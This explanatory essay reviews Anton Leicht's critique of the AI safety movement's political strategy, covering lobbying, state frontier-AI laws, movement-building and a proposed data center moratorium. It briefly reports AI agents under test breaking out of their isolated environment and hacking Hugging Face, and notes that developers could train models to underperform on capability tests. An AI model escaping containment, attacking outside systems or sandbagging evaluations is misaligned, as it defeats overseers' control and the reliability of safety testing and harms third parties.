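# Anton Leicht's critique of the AI safety movement's political strategy

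## Why Leicht thinks the lobbying strategy of 2023 stopped working

Anton Leicht is a policy analyst who writes about the politics of artificial intelligence (AI). Since February 2025 he has argued, mostly in his newsletter "Threading the Needle", that people who want governments to guard against the worst risks of AI keep choosing messages, allies and tactics that hurt their own cause. He has done lobbying himself, and he questions their political judgement more than their fears. His index page, *Political Strategy*, lists twelve essays on the theme between February and October 2025. He is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. According to its profile, *Anton Leicht*, he earlier worked in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU, and has submitted a doctoral dissertation on democratic oversight of AI agents. An older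 contributor page at Tech Policy Press, *Anton Leicht*, lists him at KIRA, an AI policy think tank.

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, advocacy groups and funders who want policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as AI helping people make biological weapons or escaping its developers' control. Much of the movement grew out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Leicht thinks the AI safety movement inherited from effective altruism a habit of trying to persuade elites rather than the general public.

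The lobbying strategy worked for a while. *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the essay of 17 February 2025 that opened the series, uses Rishi Sunak as its main example. Safety advocates met Sunak repeatedly while he was British prime minister, and Leicht credits those meetings with two results. One was the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies advanced models and that other countries later copied. The other was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which, with a follow-up in Seoul, produced safety commitments and a comprehensive scientific report.

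Politicians then became less receptive to AI safety. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the bill would have required developers to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple infrastructure, submit to annual outside audits, and keep a kill switch. OpenAI's leadership opposed it, eight Californian members of Congress wrote that its concerns were "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In February 2025 the successor to the Bletchley summit took place in Paris as the "AI Action Summit", without "safety" in its name, and US Vice President JD Vance told attendees that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The shift had started before Donald Trump returned to office. Lawfare,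 a legal-policy publication, traces it in the documents of the G7 group of rich democracies, which by 2024 were pairing AI's risks with its benefits.

### First impressions and neutral experts

Leicht first argues that in 2023 few politicians understood AI, they knew this, and few people could explain it well. Ministers therefore wanted briefings, and the experts who gave them could include a policy programme. By 2025 politicians knew more about AI but overestimated how much they knew. Leicht emphasises this overconfidence because politicians who feel well informed treat a briefing as just another pitch, which needs allies and political capital to succeed.

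The experts also no longer looked neutral. In 2023 an advocate could talk about national security to a conservative and about reining in big tech to a liberal, because neither had heard the subject framed before. Two years later AI safety was known as Biden-era tech regulation. Individual advocates had reputations too, since a staff member could find out with one search which side they had taken on SB 1047.

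These are a practitioner's observations, and Leicht offers no interviews or voting records to support them. Others in the movement had a similar impression. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, posted the same month on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, went further, arguing that the relevant parts of the US government had made up their minds and would not change them. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* puts more of the blame on execution. It argues that the movement should have insisted on sponsors from both parties for every measure it endorsed, and that it was careless to push for President Biden's executive order on AI, which by its nature had the backing of only one. If carelessness was the problem, the old approach might still work with better discipline, whereas Leicht thinks the conditions that made it work have gone.

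### Three missing levers

Leicht argues that once politicians have heard the information, lobbying becomes a contest over their priorities. He identifies three things that could make them put safety first, and thinks the movement has none of them.

Safety regulation polls well, but polls of support do not measure salience, meaning how much people weigh an issue when they vote. Voters rank AI safety far down their list of concerns, and Leicht adds that related worries such as terrorism do not rank highly either. The opposing positions benefit from being associated with subjects that voters do care about: faster AI development with growth, deregulation with less bureaucracy, and racing ahead with American supremacy.

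A cause doesn't need mass support if a major party adopts it, because that party will eventually win an election and can then act on it. Leicht thought AI safety seemed Democratic enough to attract Republican retaliation, even though Democrats neither campaigned on it nor defended it. He noted how little they said when Vance disowned safety in Paris. The history of SB 1047 supports his view, since a Democratic governor vetoed a Democratic senator's bill and Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, opposed it. There were slight signs of change by early 2026. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball on a congressional candidate who was running to the left of Wiener on AI safety, which Ball thought might be the first attempt to make frontier AI governance a campaign issue.

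The remaining route is "Secret Congress", a Washington nickname Leicht uses for the bills that pass with votes from both parties because nobody is paying attention. A bill can pass this way only if its economic and political downsides are small. Otherwise, one side gains by publicizing it and making it partisan. Leicht thinks many safety demands would cost money and reduce growth, and that their political downsides are even greater because they conflict with deregulation and the wish to beat China.

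Leicht considers whether events might solve the problem. Support for nuclear power fell after the Three Mile Island accident, and natural disasters help environmental causes. AI might be different, he writes, because it "could go well up until it goes really badly", so the first serious accident might also be catastrophic.

### Renaming safety as security

Leicht admits that his February essay offers little positive advice. Most of its practical content is a warning against two mistakes. The more tempting one in early 2025 was to rename the same programme "AI security" and learn to "speak Republican". He imagines Paulus, head of AI security, arriving in Congress to argue for limits on open-source models, where everyone notices that he closely resembles Saulus, head of AI safety. Paulus then has to explain what has changed, and "security sounds great to Republicans" doesn't explain it. Leicht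 argues that a new name can signal a new agenda only once the agenda has changed. He asked which of its 2023 recommendations the movement was willing to give up, and saw very little discussion of the question.

In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (20 May 2025), Leicht returns to this and addresses the whole field of frontier AI policy. Much of the field had concluded that transformative AI might arrive during Trump's term and that it had to act then or lose the chance. Organisations that had spent years making left-of-centre arguments began to promise American dominance. Leicht thinks this fails with Republicans because they can see through it. An administration already in power has many new groups seeking its favour, and AI policy groups have few people with the party background to get the tone right. A group that tries and fails loses its standing as a somewhat neutral expert and gains nothing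 in return.

Republicans will believe a group has moved right only if it gives something up, usually goodwill among Democrats, and the harm from that comes later. Leicht thought Democrats were likely to need their own technology platform soon, and groups that had moved right would have no hand in writing it. He considered the worst outcome the most likely, in which a group fails to change Republican policy but sounds right-wing enough that Democrats reject it too. He also thought moving right damaged the groups' ideas, because they start to discard any proposal the current Congress wouldn't pass and lend their authority to slogans that others use. When the Trump administration scrapped Biden's limits on AI chip exports, against the advice of most of the field, it justified the decision with the same talk of winning the AI race that the field had been repeating.

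Leicht does not rule out alignment with Republicans. He thinks groups that have long been hawkish on China, or that care about AI's effect on American workers, have real common ground with them and should use it. But he thinks groups that work on treaties with China, close oversight of AI companies or liability law should not pretend to be aligned. He also grants that much of his case does not apply for anyone who expects AI to improve itself so fast that policy after 2028 hardly matters. His premise that the Republicans might well lose the midterms has held up so far. After the November 2026 vote, Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January.

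Some in the movement went on to debate whether advocates should talk about extinction at all, a question Leicht had not raised. A LessWrong response, *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, welcomed his essay as a call for reframing, which is nearly the opposite of his point. Its writer, a self-described outsider, said that the movement seems to be only about how to stop AI from killing everyone, and that voters will not act on a danger they cannot feel. A commenter replied that this description of the movement fairly summarized their own view, and that the focus might well be "unsexy" but was still the thing worth caring about.

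*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* supports the reply with a political example. Its writer had urged friends who were drafting SB 1047 to name the extinction threat openly and ask for enforceable rules. They were more cautious, but the legislature weakened the bill anyway and Newsom vetoed it. Caution did not get the bill into law, though one bill is not enough to show whether bluntness would have done better. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers evidence against bluntness with the public. It cites a randomised, pre-registered study in which 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100. That is a good reason not to open a leaflet with extinction, but it is weaker evidence about a private meeting with a legislator, which is the setting Leicht had in mind when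 he wrote about Paulus.

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is less pessimistic about the same decline in government interest. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she recommends three kinds of work at once. Advocates can keep making the case to officials and the public. This assumes that some people would care more if they knew more, which she calls reasonable but limited. Advocates can also look for policies that lower AI risk and serve a goal the government already has, such as AI tools for vaccine development, better official monitoring of AI capabilities, or plans for responding to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Finally, they can draft rules that have no chance today, so that the rules are ready if an incident changes minds.

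Whittlestone and Leicht are close on shared goals, since she insists that the overlap be genuine and warns against "shoehorning" safety in under false pretences. They disagree about information, which Leicht thinks has lost most of its influence, and about how much to expect from an incident. Whittlestone's advice on incidents has held up well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had broken out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was serious but not catastrophic, the kind of warning that Leicht had said nobody could count on.

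### Quick wins and the state laws

Leicht also warned against "poisoned" wins, which look good to funders and staff but make the movement enemies. His three examples were getting the most out of any international and European rules that survive, joining coalitions against job losses or data centers, and backing state legislation, including another fight like the one over SB 1047 in California. He argued that state laws could do little about companies with federal backing, while opponents would cite every bad outcome. If a clause in a sprawling state bill drove three start-ups away, the safety movement would get the blame. He suggested that the movement might even publicly distance itself from such bills.

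The movement did the opposite, and three states have since legislated. California enacted SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, in 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as built on the same core template. Each requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, set out the shared thresholds: a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The main differences are these:

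| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm that counts as catastrophic | more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage | 100 people, or $1 billion in damage | more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | no | no | yes, from 2028 |
| Status in December 2026 | in force since January 2026 | enacted, then amended | signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |

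New York's legislature had at first passed an audit requirement as well. Negotiators removed it after months of industry pressure, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

The safety movement did meet political opposition. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's blog (WLF 2026), Trump demanded a single federal standard in November 2025 and signed an executive order to that end a month later. A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI policy with the word "Californication" in its title, and one of its witnesses, Thierer, made the partisan charge outright in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht counts $200 million in super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections) ready to target safety advocates.

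It is hard to say how much of this the safety laws caused. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, ranging from simple disclosure rules to bans on new data centers. Trump objected to having fifty sets of rules, whatever their content. Leicht could fairly answer that he predicted opponents would lump everything together. But his specific account depends on a law that hurts start-ups, and a company with $500 million in revenue is not a start-up.

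The opposition was also less uniform than he expected. SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to NBC News figures cited in anintent (2026), and the NYU Stern Center notes that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the lobbying campaign against it. Congress had already rejected a proposal to bar states from regulating AI at all. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, even though the institute is a centre-right think tank that might have led the opposition. A near-unanimous vote for a disclosure law looks a lot like Secret Congress at state level. It fits Leicht's own theory that undemanding measures pass and demanding ones become partisan, and it suggests he was too quick to treat every state bill as demanding.

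The strongest defence of state action from the time was *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025), published by the Institute for Law and AI. It answers writers who accept that AI could cause disasters but who opposed SB 1047 and RAISE in the hope of a better federal law. Salib replied that their objections (vague terms, stretched enforcers, a heavier burden on small firms) apply to practically any law. He argued that no federal safety law was on offer, so blocking RAISE would leave the country with nothing. He also argued that a single state law creates no patchwork, that other states could copy it more easily than write their own, and that Congress could still override bad laws if they multiplied. He was right about copying, as the common template shows. So far he has also been right about Congress, which has passed no comprehensive AI law,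 although a draft bill of June 2026 would override state laws for three years.

Leicht's other claim, that state laws would achieve little, has better support. SB 53 requires a company to write its own safety plan and follow it. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its plan when it released a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the plan's wording ambiguous and denied any violation. The group's founder remarked on "how low the floor SB 53 sets". After the Hugging Face hack, a state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a report. Public information about the hack comes from OpenAI and from outside investigators whom the company let in on its own terms.

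Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it would have started mandatory audits. Both had campaigned for the bill, so neither is neutral, and Khanna and Lofgren say they do not regret opposing it. But the gap Wiener and Calvin point to comes from concessions Wiener made to get a signature, and a federal law with the same concessions would have the same gap. OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened.

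California Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, asking a court to make the company change its practices and surrender profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. Both are general provisions that long predate any AI safety bill.

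## The dispute over building a popular movement for AI safety

Advocates who accept Leicht's account of why lobbying stalled can still use it to argue for a popular movement, which he opposes. If politicians will act only when voters make them, safety advocates could organise voters. Several groups were trying to do this by the summer of 2025, and on 3 September Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, hoping to stop them.

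Leicht objected to movement-building, meaning deliberate, funded work to create an organised public constituency for AI safety, and he pointed to three signs of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction from AI, were two weeks away from publishing a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt development of more capable AI, had made national headlines in Britain with a campaign against Google DeepMind. And MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had started steering young people towards organising. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. The book's publicity also reached people outside the field. Zvi Mowshowitz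 mentions seeing a subway advertisement for it in *AI #134*, an instalment of his weekly AI newsletter.

### Why a movement would struggle to stay on course

Leicht argues that a shared commitment to a loose idea and a few specific demands holds a movement together. Members judge the movement by whether it wins those demands. Leaders who change the demands look like traitors, and members start fighting each other. So a movement needs demands that will still make sense in a few years, and Leicht thinks AI safety has none to offer.

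He had given the reason on 1 July 2025 in *A Moving Target*, which uses the EU's AI Act as its main example. The drafters first aimed the law at particular AI systems in use. When general-purpose models arrived, they added pre-release duties and thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Developers then found they could improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each task, which made training compute a poor guide to what a model could do. Leicht thinks SB 1047's thresholds would have aged just as badly. He admitted that if the US government asked him for the ideal AI policy, he would not have a strong answer.

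Leicht considered two ways around this. The first is to push for rules that make sense whatever form AI takes, such as whistleblower protections and reporting requirements. He supports these rules but thinks they make poor politics, because an advocate who calls AI the riskiest thing ever and then asks for minimal provisions gives a politician little to champion. The second is to pass rules that take effect only once AI reaches a set level of capability. That would require much better tests than exist now, since a developer could train a model to underperform on them. Legislators also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

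The September essay applies this to popular campaigns. Leicht says that a movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on a training threshold of 10^25 operations, would already be stuck with an unworkable demand. A popular movement can't drop such a demand as quickly as a small group of experts can. He compares this to Brexit, where the Leave campaign united people who disliked the European Union for many different reasons behind one demand, and won. Its supporters did not move on together to another cause, and Leicht cites the UK Independence Party's weak results after the referendum. He thinks AI safety lacks a goal as big as leaving the EU, and that people won't protest in the streets for transparency rules. PauseAI would presumably offer the pause as that goal.

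The movement also has no public measure of success, because nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone can count road deaths. Some apparent victories for AI safety might even make things worse, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally. Organisers who want to change course therefore have no evidence to show their members, and Leicht expects the movement to cling to outdated demands or lose direction.

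### Jobs and movement capture

Leicht doubts that organisers can recruit a mass following with arguments about loss of control, since most people want AI regulated for other reasons. They would have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment, inequality and big tech. He predicts movement capture, in which these more popular causes take over the movement's aims. A politician could then satisfy the movement with almost any restriction on AI, whether or not it made a catastrophe less likely.

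Jobs are the cause most likely to take over. Leicht gives three reasons in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, from February 2025: voters notice unemployment, including other people's; job security strongly affects how they vote; and parties already have "pro-jobs" policies ready. He noticed that when executives announced Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, and promised a scientific revolution, reporters kept asking about employment. Two months later, in *The political economy of AI*, he told the newsletter Faster, Please that Democrats could win by blaming job losses on the Trump administration's closeness to tech, and that he would then expect "very restrictive policy".

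The February essay describes three options for safety advocates without choosing one. They could side with threatened workers, as supporters of SB 1047 did when they sought support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, but this would make it harder to work with technology enthusiasts in the Trump administration. They could side with those enthusiasts, but then they would share the blame if the public turned against AI. Or they could stay neutral, but then nobody might sponsor their proposals. Leicht concedes that costly measures, such as slowing development, will not pass "in backrooms on technocratic consensus" and need political support. This is close to the best argument for a movement, and the September essay does not fully answer it.

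Leicht instead proposes narrow groups, each speaking for a particular constituency on an issue it already cares about. He suggests workers and artists as constituencies, and his model is the youth group Encode, which made progress by backing legislation on child sexual abuse material. A group like this has a stable issue, so other causes are less likely to capture it, and its mistakes do not reflect on AI safety as a whole. But Encode is broader than that, since its general counsel campaigned for SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks rather than one constituency's concerns.

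### The Senate vote of July 2025

Leicht also thinks a movement would damage existing support. Politicians do not care much about the votes of 5,000 activists, he argues, but they treat activists as a sign of what many more people think. If it emerges that funders recruited them, the sign loses its value. Opponents can then accuse the movement of astroturfing, or presenting organised or paid support as spontaneous, and can extend the accusation to people nobody recruited.

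His main evidence is the defeat of the state-law moratorium, a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters had put it into a large budget bill, and at the start of July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Leicht noted at the time that the opposition ranged from Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a hard-right Republican congresswoman, to the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren. In September he gave much of the credit to public feeling voiced by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks senators were persuaded because the anger was real and the moratorium's supporters had no reply to it. If safety funders had spent the previous year organising populist conservatives, those supporters could have dismissed the calls to Senate offices as paid for.

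The case does not show that unorganised support works better. Organised groups fought the moratorium too. In AI Now Institute's *The GOP bill that would unleash AI is getting closer to passing*, Amba Kak argued that the moratorium would stop states from protecting children, workers and people's privacy. Leicht acknowledges in a footnote that PauseAI also took part, but says its contribution was tiny next to "the Bannon-led push". That push was itself organised, since it had a leader. Bannon matters to Leicht's argument because he had his own standing on the right and was not a product of AI safety money. The vote supports a narrower lesson, that Republican senators listen to people with influence among Republican voters.

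In July, Leicht also drew a different lesson from the same fight. He wrote that it had been much closer than the 99 to 1 vote suggests, and that opponents were weaker because they could not say what laws they wanted states to pass. Better organisation might have helped with that problem.

His prediction about astroturfing accusations came true within weeks, at least in part. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, suggested in October that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or for hidden billionaires. The safety groups called this intimidation. But Leicht had written in September that officials were already tracking safety funding and discounting advice linked to it. If opponents make the accusation whether or not there is a popular movement, not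 building one protects safety advocates less than he implies.

### Whether protesters hurt the experts

Leicht also worries about guilt by association. Few people know much about AI safety, so he expects them to judge it by whatever they see first, and protests are more visible than policy papers. He says AI safety already suffered from its links to Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency founder, even though that connection got little press.

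Research on other causes is more encouraging about protest. It examines the radical flank effect, which is the help or harm that a cause's radical wing does to its moderates. Leicht accepts that much of this research finds a benefit, but only where the public can clearly tell the moderates from the radicals. He doubts this would hold for AI safety, because the same funders might pay for both the protesters and the policy experts.

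Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites an example from Social Change Lab, which studies protest. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group said its direct action had failed. Social Change Lab still credits it with drawing attention to insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress and policy changed. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the lab's report on AI, says the effect can also be negative, particularly if people turn violent. The case fits Leicht's condition, since the roadblockers had their own name and a tactic clearly distinct from lobbying. It cannot show that this separation caused the outcome, because there is no similar case without it.

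Outsiders do seem to confuse the activists and moderates in AI safety. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, joked on Twitter that many people thought PauseAI's position was the effective altruist one: "Sadly, it isn't." Zvi quoted her in *AI #132 Part 2* in September 2025 and confirmed that few of the people worried about extinction favoured a pause at the time. One activist's impression of social media is weak evidence of this confusion, but it is consistent with what Leicht feared.

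Moderate groups can try to distance themselves from extreme rhetoric. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired the former television producer John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, this happened after podcast clips emerged in which Sherman called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down.

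Gabriel Alfour of the advocacy group ControlAI thinks this concern about reputation is misplaced. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that most members of the public and most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI. He thinks advocates mainly need to tell them about it, and that policy groups worry about respectability because they wrongly believe the difficulty lies in persuasion. Leicht, by contrast, thinks politicians have already heard the argument and turned to other issues.

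### The replies to Leicht

Sherman was also the angriest critic in the comments under Leicht's essay. He objected that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who hears about a danger to everyone's children, and asked whether any mass movement had ever succeeded without the masses. He added that people trust their neighbours more than experts. Leicht replied that he had never told anyone to stay out of the debate. He opposed only the strategic incubation of a movement, which he thought would hurt people like Sherman by making their work look bought. He also said that if the public was as ready to act as Sherman believed, nobody needed to build a movement.

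With this clarification, Leicht concedes more than he seems to notice. Only his argument about astroturfing depends on who pays for the movement. His other arguments also apply to a movement that arose by itself, which would still attract more popular causes, embarrass the experts and struggle to change its demands. It is also hard to tell which activists were incubated. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025 and organised a protest in San Francisco the following March. He has also been a fellow at an eight-week incubator for people who make videos about AI safety. An opponent could call his activism astroturf, though a stipend is unlikely to have motivated a hunger strike.

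Another commenter questioned the Brexit comparison. Less than ten years after the referendum, the same coalition had reunited under the same leader, complaining that elites had thwarted Brexit. A populist movement for a pause might likewise keep raising its demands and blame AI elites for each failure. The commenter thought this supported Leicht's overall case, because such a movement would be unlikely to produce good policy. However, it weakens his claim that movements cannot change their demands.

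Transformer's two articles make the fullest case for a movement. The first, from late 2025, compares AI safety with climate campaigning, where groups with very different methods share the goal of limiting warming. Rogers doubts that Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centers and researchers worried about superintelligence share a goal that clear, though she thinks regular meetings might produce one. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects an alliance with broader anti-AI groups to fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and cites the arguments over data centers' water use as an example. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the comparison with the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying with popular pressure. That campaign took twenty years to end the trade, and many people worried about AI think they have less time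 than that.

The second article, from April 2026, responds directly to Leicht. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls Leicht's view typical of the field's "anti-politics". McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the constituencies that take part will shape the result. Leicht told Transformer that there is "a huge epistemic gap" between AI insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it. McCoy's argument is strong against staying out of politics altogether, but weaker against Leicht's narrow groups, because they would also take part.

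Mowshowitz had argued with Leicht earlier over an essay that Leicht published on 30 January 2025 about the politics of a rapid AI takeoff. In *AI #102*, Mowshowitz doubted that workers would resist AI much. He saw essentially no resistance in programming, the first major profession AI had entered in earnest, and he had expected far more resistance from doctors and lawyers as well. He thought the dockworkers Leicht used as an example were a special case, because they had unusual bargaining power and a presidential election was near. He did expect AI's salience to "radically increase", and thought an anti-AI party would have a large advantage in 2028, though probably for the wrong reasons. He added that public opinion of AI would hardly matter if it became superhuman quickly.

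Leicht answered in a note to his February essay that the coding tools of the time were not yet replacing anyone, and that resistance would come with better agents. He also thought that politics matters even if superhuman AI is close, because politics determines how fast companies can build it and which safeguards governments can adopt beforehand.

### What happened in 2026

Mowshowitz was right about salience. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) reports that AI gained more salience among US voters in the previous year than any other issue. But an issue can rise quickly from a low base without deciding many votes. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, an interview with Leicht, the host says the issue feels far more prominent than six months earlier and mentions data center protests spreading across the country.

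Other polls measure dislike of AI instead. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably, on net, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It also cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. The arguments that motivate the safety movement therefore explain little of the growing hostility to AI. For Leicht, this shows which causes would take over a joint movement, while Transformer concludes that people worried about existential risk must join other causes to get any attention at all.

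Trazzi's protest, Stop the AI Race, took place outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco in March 2026. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and one sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd around a banner about saving jobs, which is roughly the movement Leicht had said would replace the safety movement. The turnout suggests that safety advocates have not built much of a movement for others to capture. Popular anger about AI has mostly developed separately from their work.

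On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a twenty-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, and he has pleaded not guilty to charges including attempted murder. He had written online about existential risk from AI and, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence".

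This is the kind of association Leicht had warned about, and it reached PauseAI even though the group forbids its members to break the law. It is harder to establish whether the experts have lost any influence as a result. Many social media users with no connection to AI safety cheered the attack, so it did not simply turn the public against the cause. Transformer argues that a larger movement would make violence less likely by giving frightened people something useful to do, and notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not produced the violence one might expect. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it for AI.

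Some of the people Leicht was trying to dissuade have since found a powerful populist ally in Senator Bernie Sanders, who met Yudkowsky and Soares at their institute's offices in Berkeley in February 2026. LabourList reports that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have made AI a major campaign topic, treat human-level AI as a near-term possibility, and support both efforts to slow its development and policies to protect workers.

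## The dispute over campaigning for a pause in AI development

In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI companies to pause for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. On 25 March 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known politicians on the American left, announced a bill to impose a moratorium on building AI data centers. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

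The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading any data center that develops or runs AI models at scale, or that exceeds 20 megawatts and has the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The ban would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centers would also have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and nearby communities would get a veto. One of these laws would have to explicitly end the moratorium.

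From the day of enactment, the Commerce Department would also have to block exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover everything from product approval to union jobs, so probably no country would qualify at first. Companies could still train new models in their existing data centers, but Leicht expects AI development to come close to a halt because he thinks a ban on building new ones would crash the AI market.

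Mowshowitz praised Sanders for taking extinction seriously but opposed the bill. In *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* (2026), he argued that if Congress should pass safeguards, the bill should contain them. He thought that, given the state of Congress, a ban that lasts until Congress acts is simply a ban. Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed no progress on the Senate bill since its introduction. A House version followed in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

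### Leicht's case against a pause

Leicht published *Press Play To Continue* the week after the announcement. He wrote it for people who worry mainly about catastrophe and would accept heavy economic costs to avoid one, and he argues that even they should oppose a pause.

He starts from the claim that AI is developing under unusually good conditions. Researchers found the key techniques about as early as the hardware allowed, so there is little "compute overhang", meaning spare computing power that a new discovery could suddenly exploit. Progress depends on building more computing capacity, which leaves time to correct mistakes and means regulators need to watch only a few large companies. Several private companies share the lead, so no government or single company controls the technology. Democracies control most of the supply chain, which gives their voters some power over it.

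Leicht doubts that these conditions would survive a long interruption, and he doesn't want to "reshuffle the deck". If investors lost their money, others might take over the field. Governments paid little attention while the industry grew in San Francisco, but they now know what AI could do and might behave differently the second time.

The Republican senator Josh Hawley sympathized with the concerns behind the bill, and pause advocates were encouraged by the support from both parties. Leicht thinks this is the wrong kind of bipartisanship. Ideas that appeal to both the populist left and the populist right, such as a cap on credit card interest, have rarely become law, because moderates can block them in the Senate and distrust anything both fringes like. He expects moderates to condemn the moratorium as an easy way to show that their own AI bills, by contrast, are not hostile to growth.

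Limits on data centers have some support closer to the political center. Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with local moratoriums and 12 states considering their own. According to StationLM's *The AI Daily Brief*, a podcast summary and therefore weak evidence, Governor Kathy Hochul has signed a moratorium in New York and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas has held up new permits. Hochul was concerned about small towns negotiating with huge companies and Abbott about the electricity grid, and neither concern would lead a senator to support a national halt to AI.

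Leicht accepts that an upheaval could still unite the whole anti-AI coalition behind a pause, but he thinks the result would be worse than no pause. Because the coalition's more popular causes would shape the law, he expects it to make releasing products harder but leave companies free to develop AI internally. The moratorium bill supports him here, because its approval requirement applies to products before release and does not mention models that a company keeps for its own use.

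Leicht worries most that a pause would come without an international treaty. If only the United States stops, he argues, chips, money and researchers will eventually move elsewhere, and development will resume out of reach of American voters. A treaty would be slow to negotiate, and a single country that stayed out could become a haven for developers. Leicht thinks the US has too little goodwill among its allies and too little leverage over China to make everyone join. Politicians who want a victory before the presidential primaries would therefore pass a national pause and promise a treaty later.

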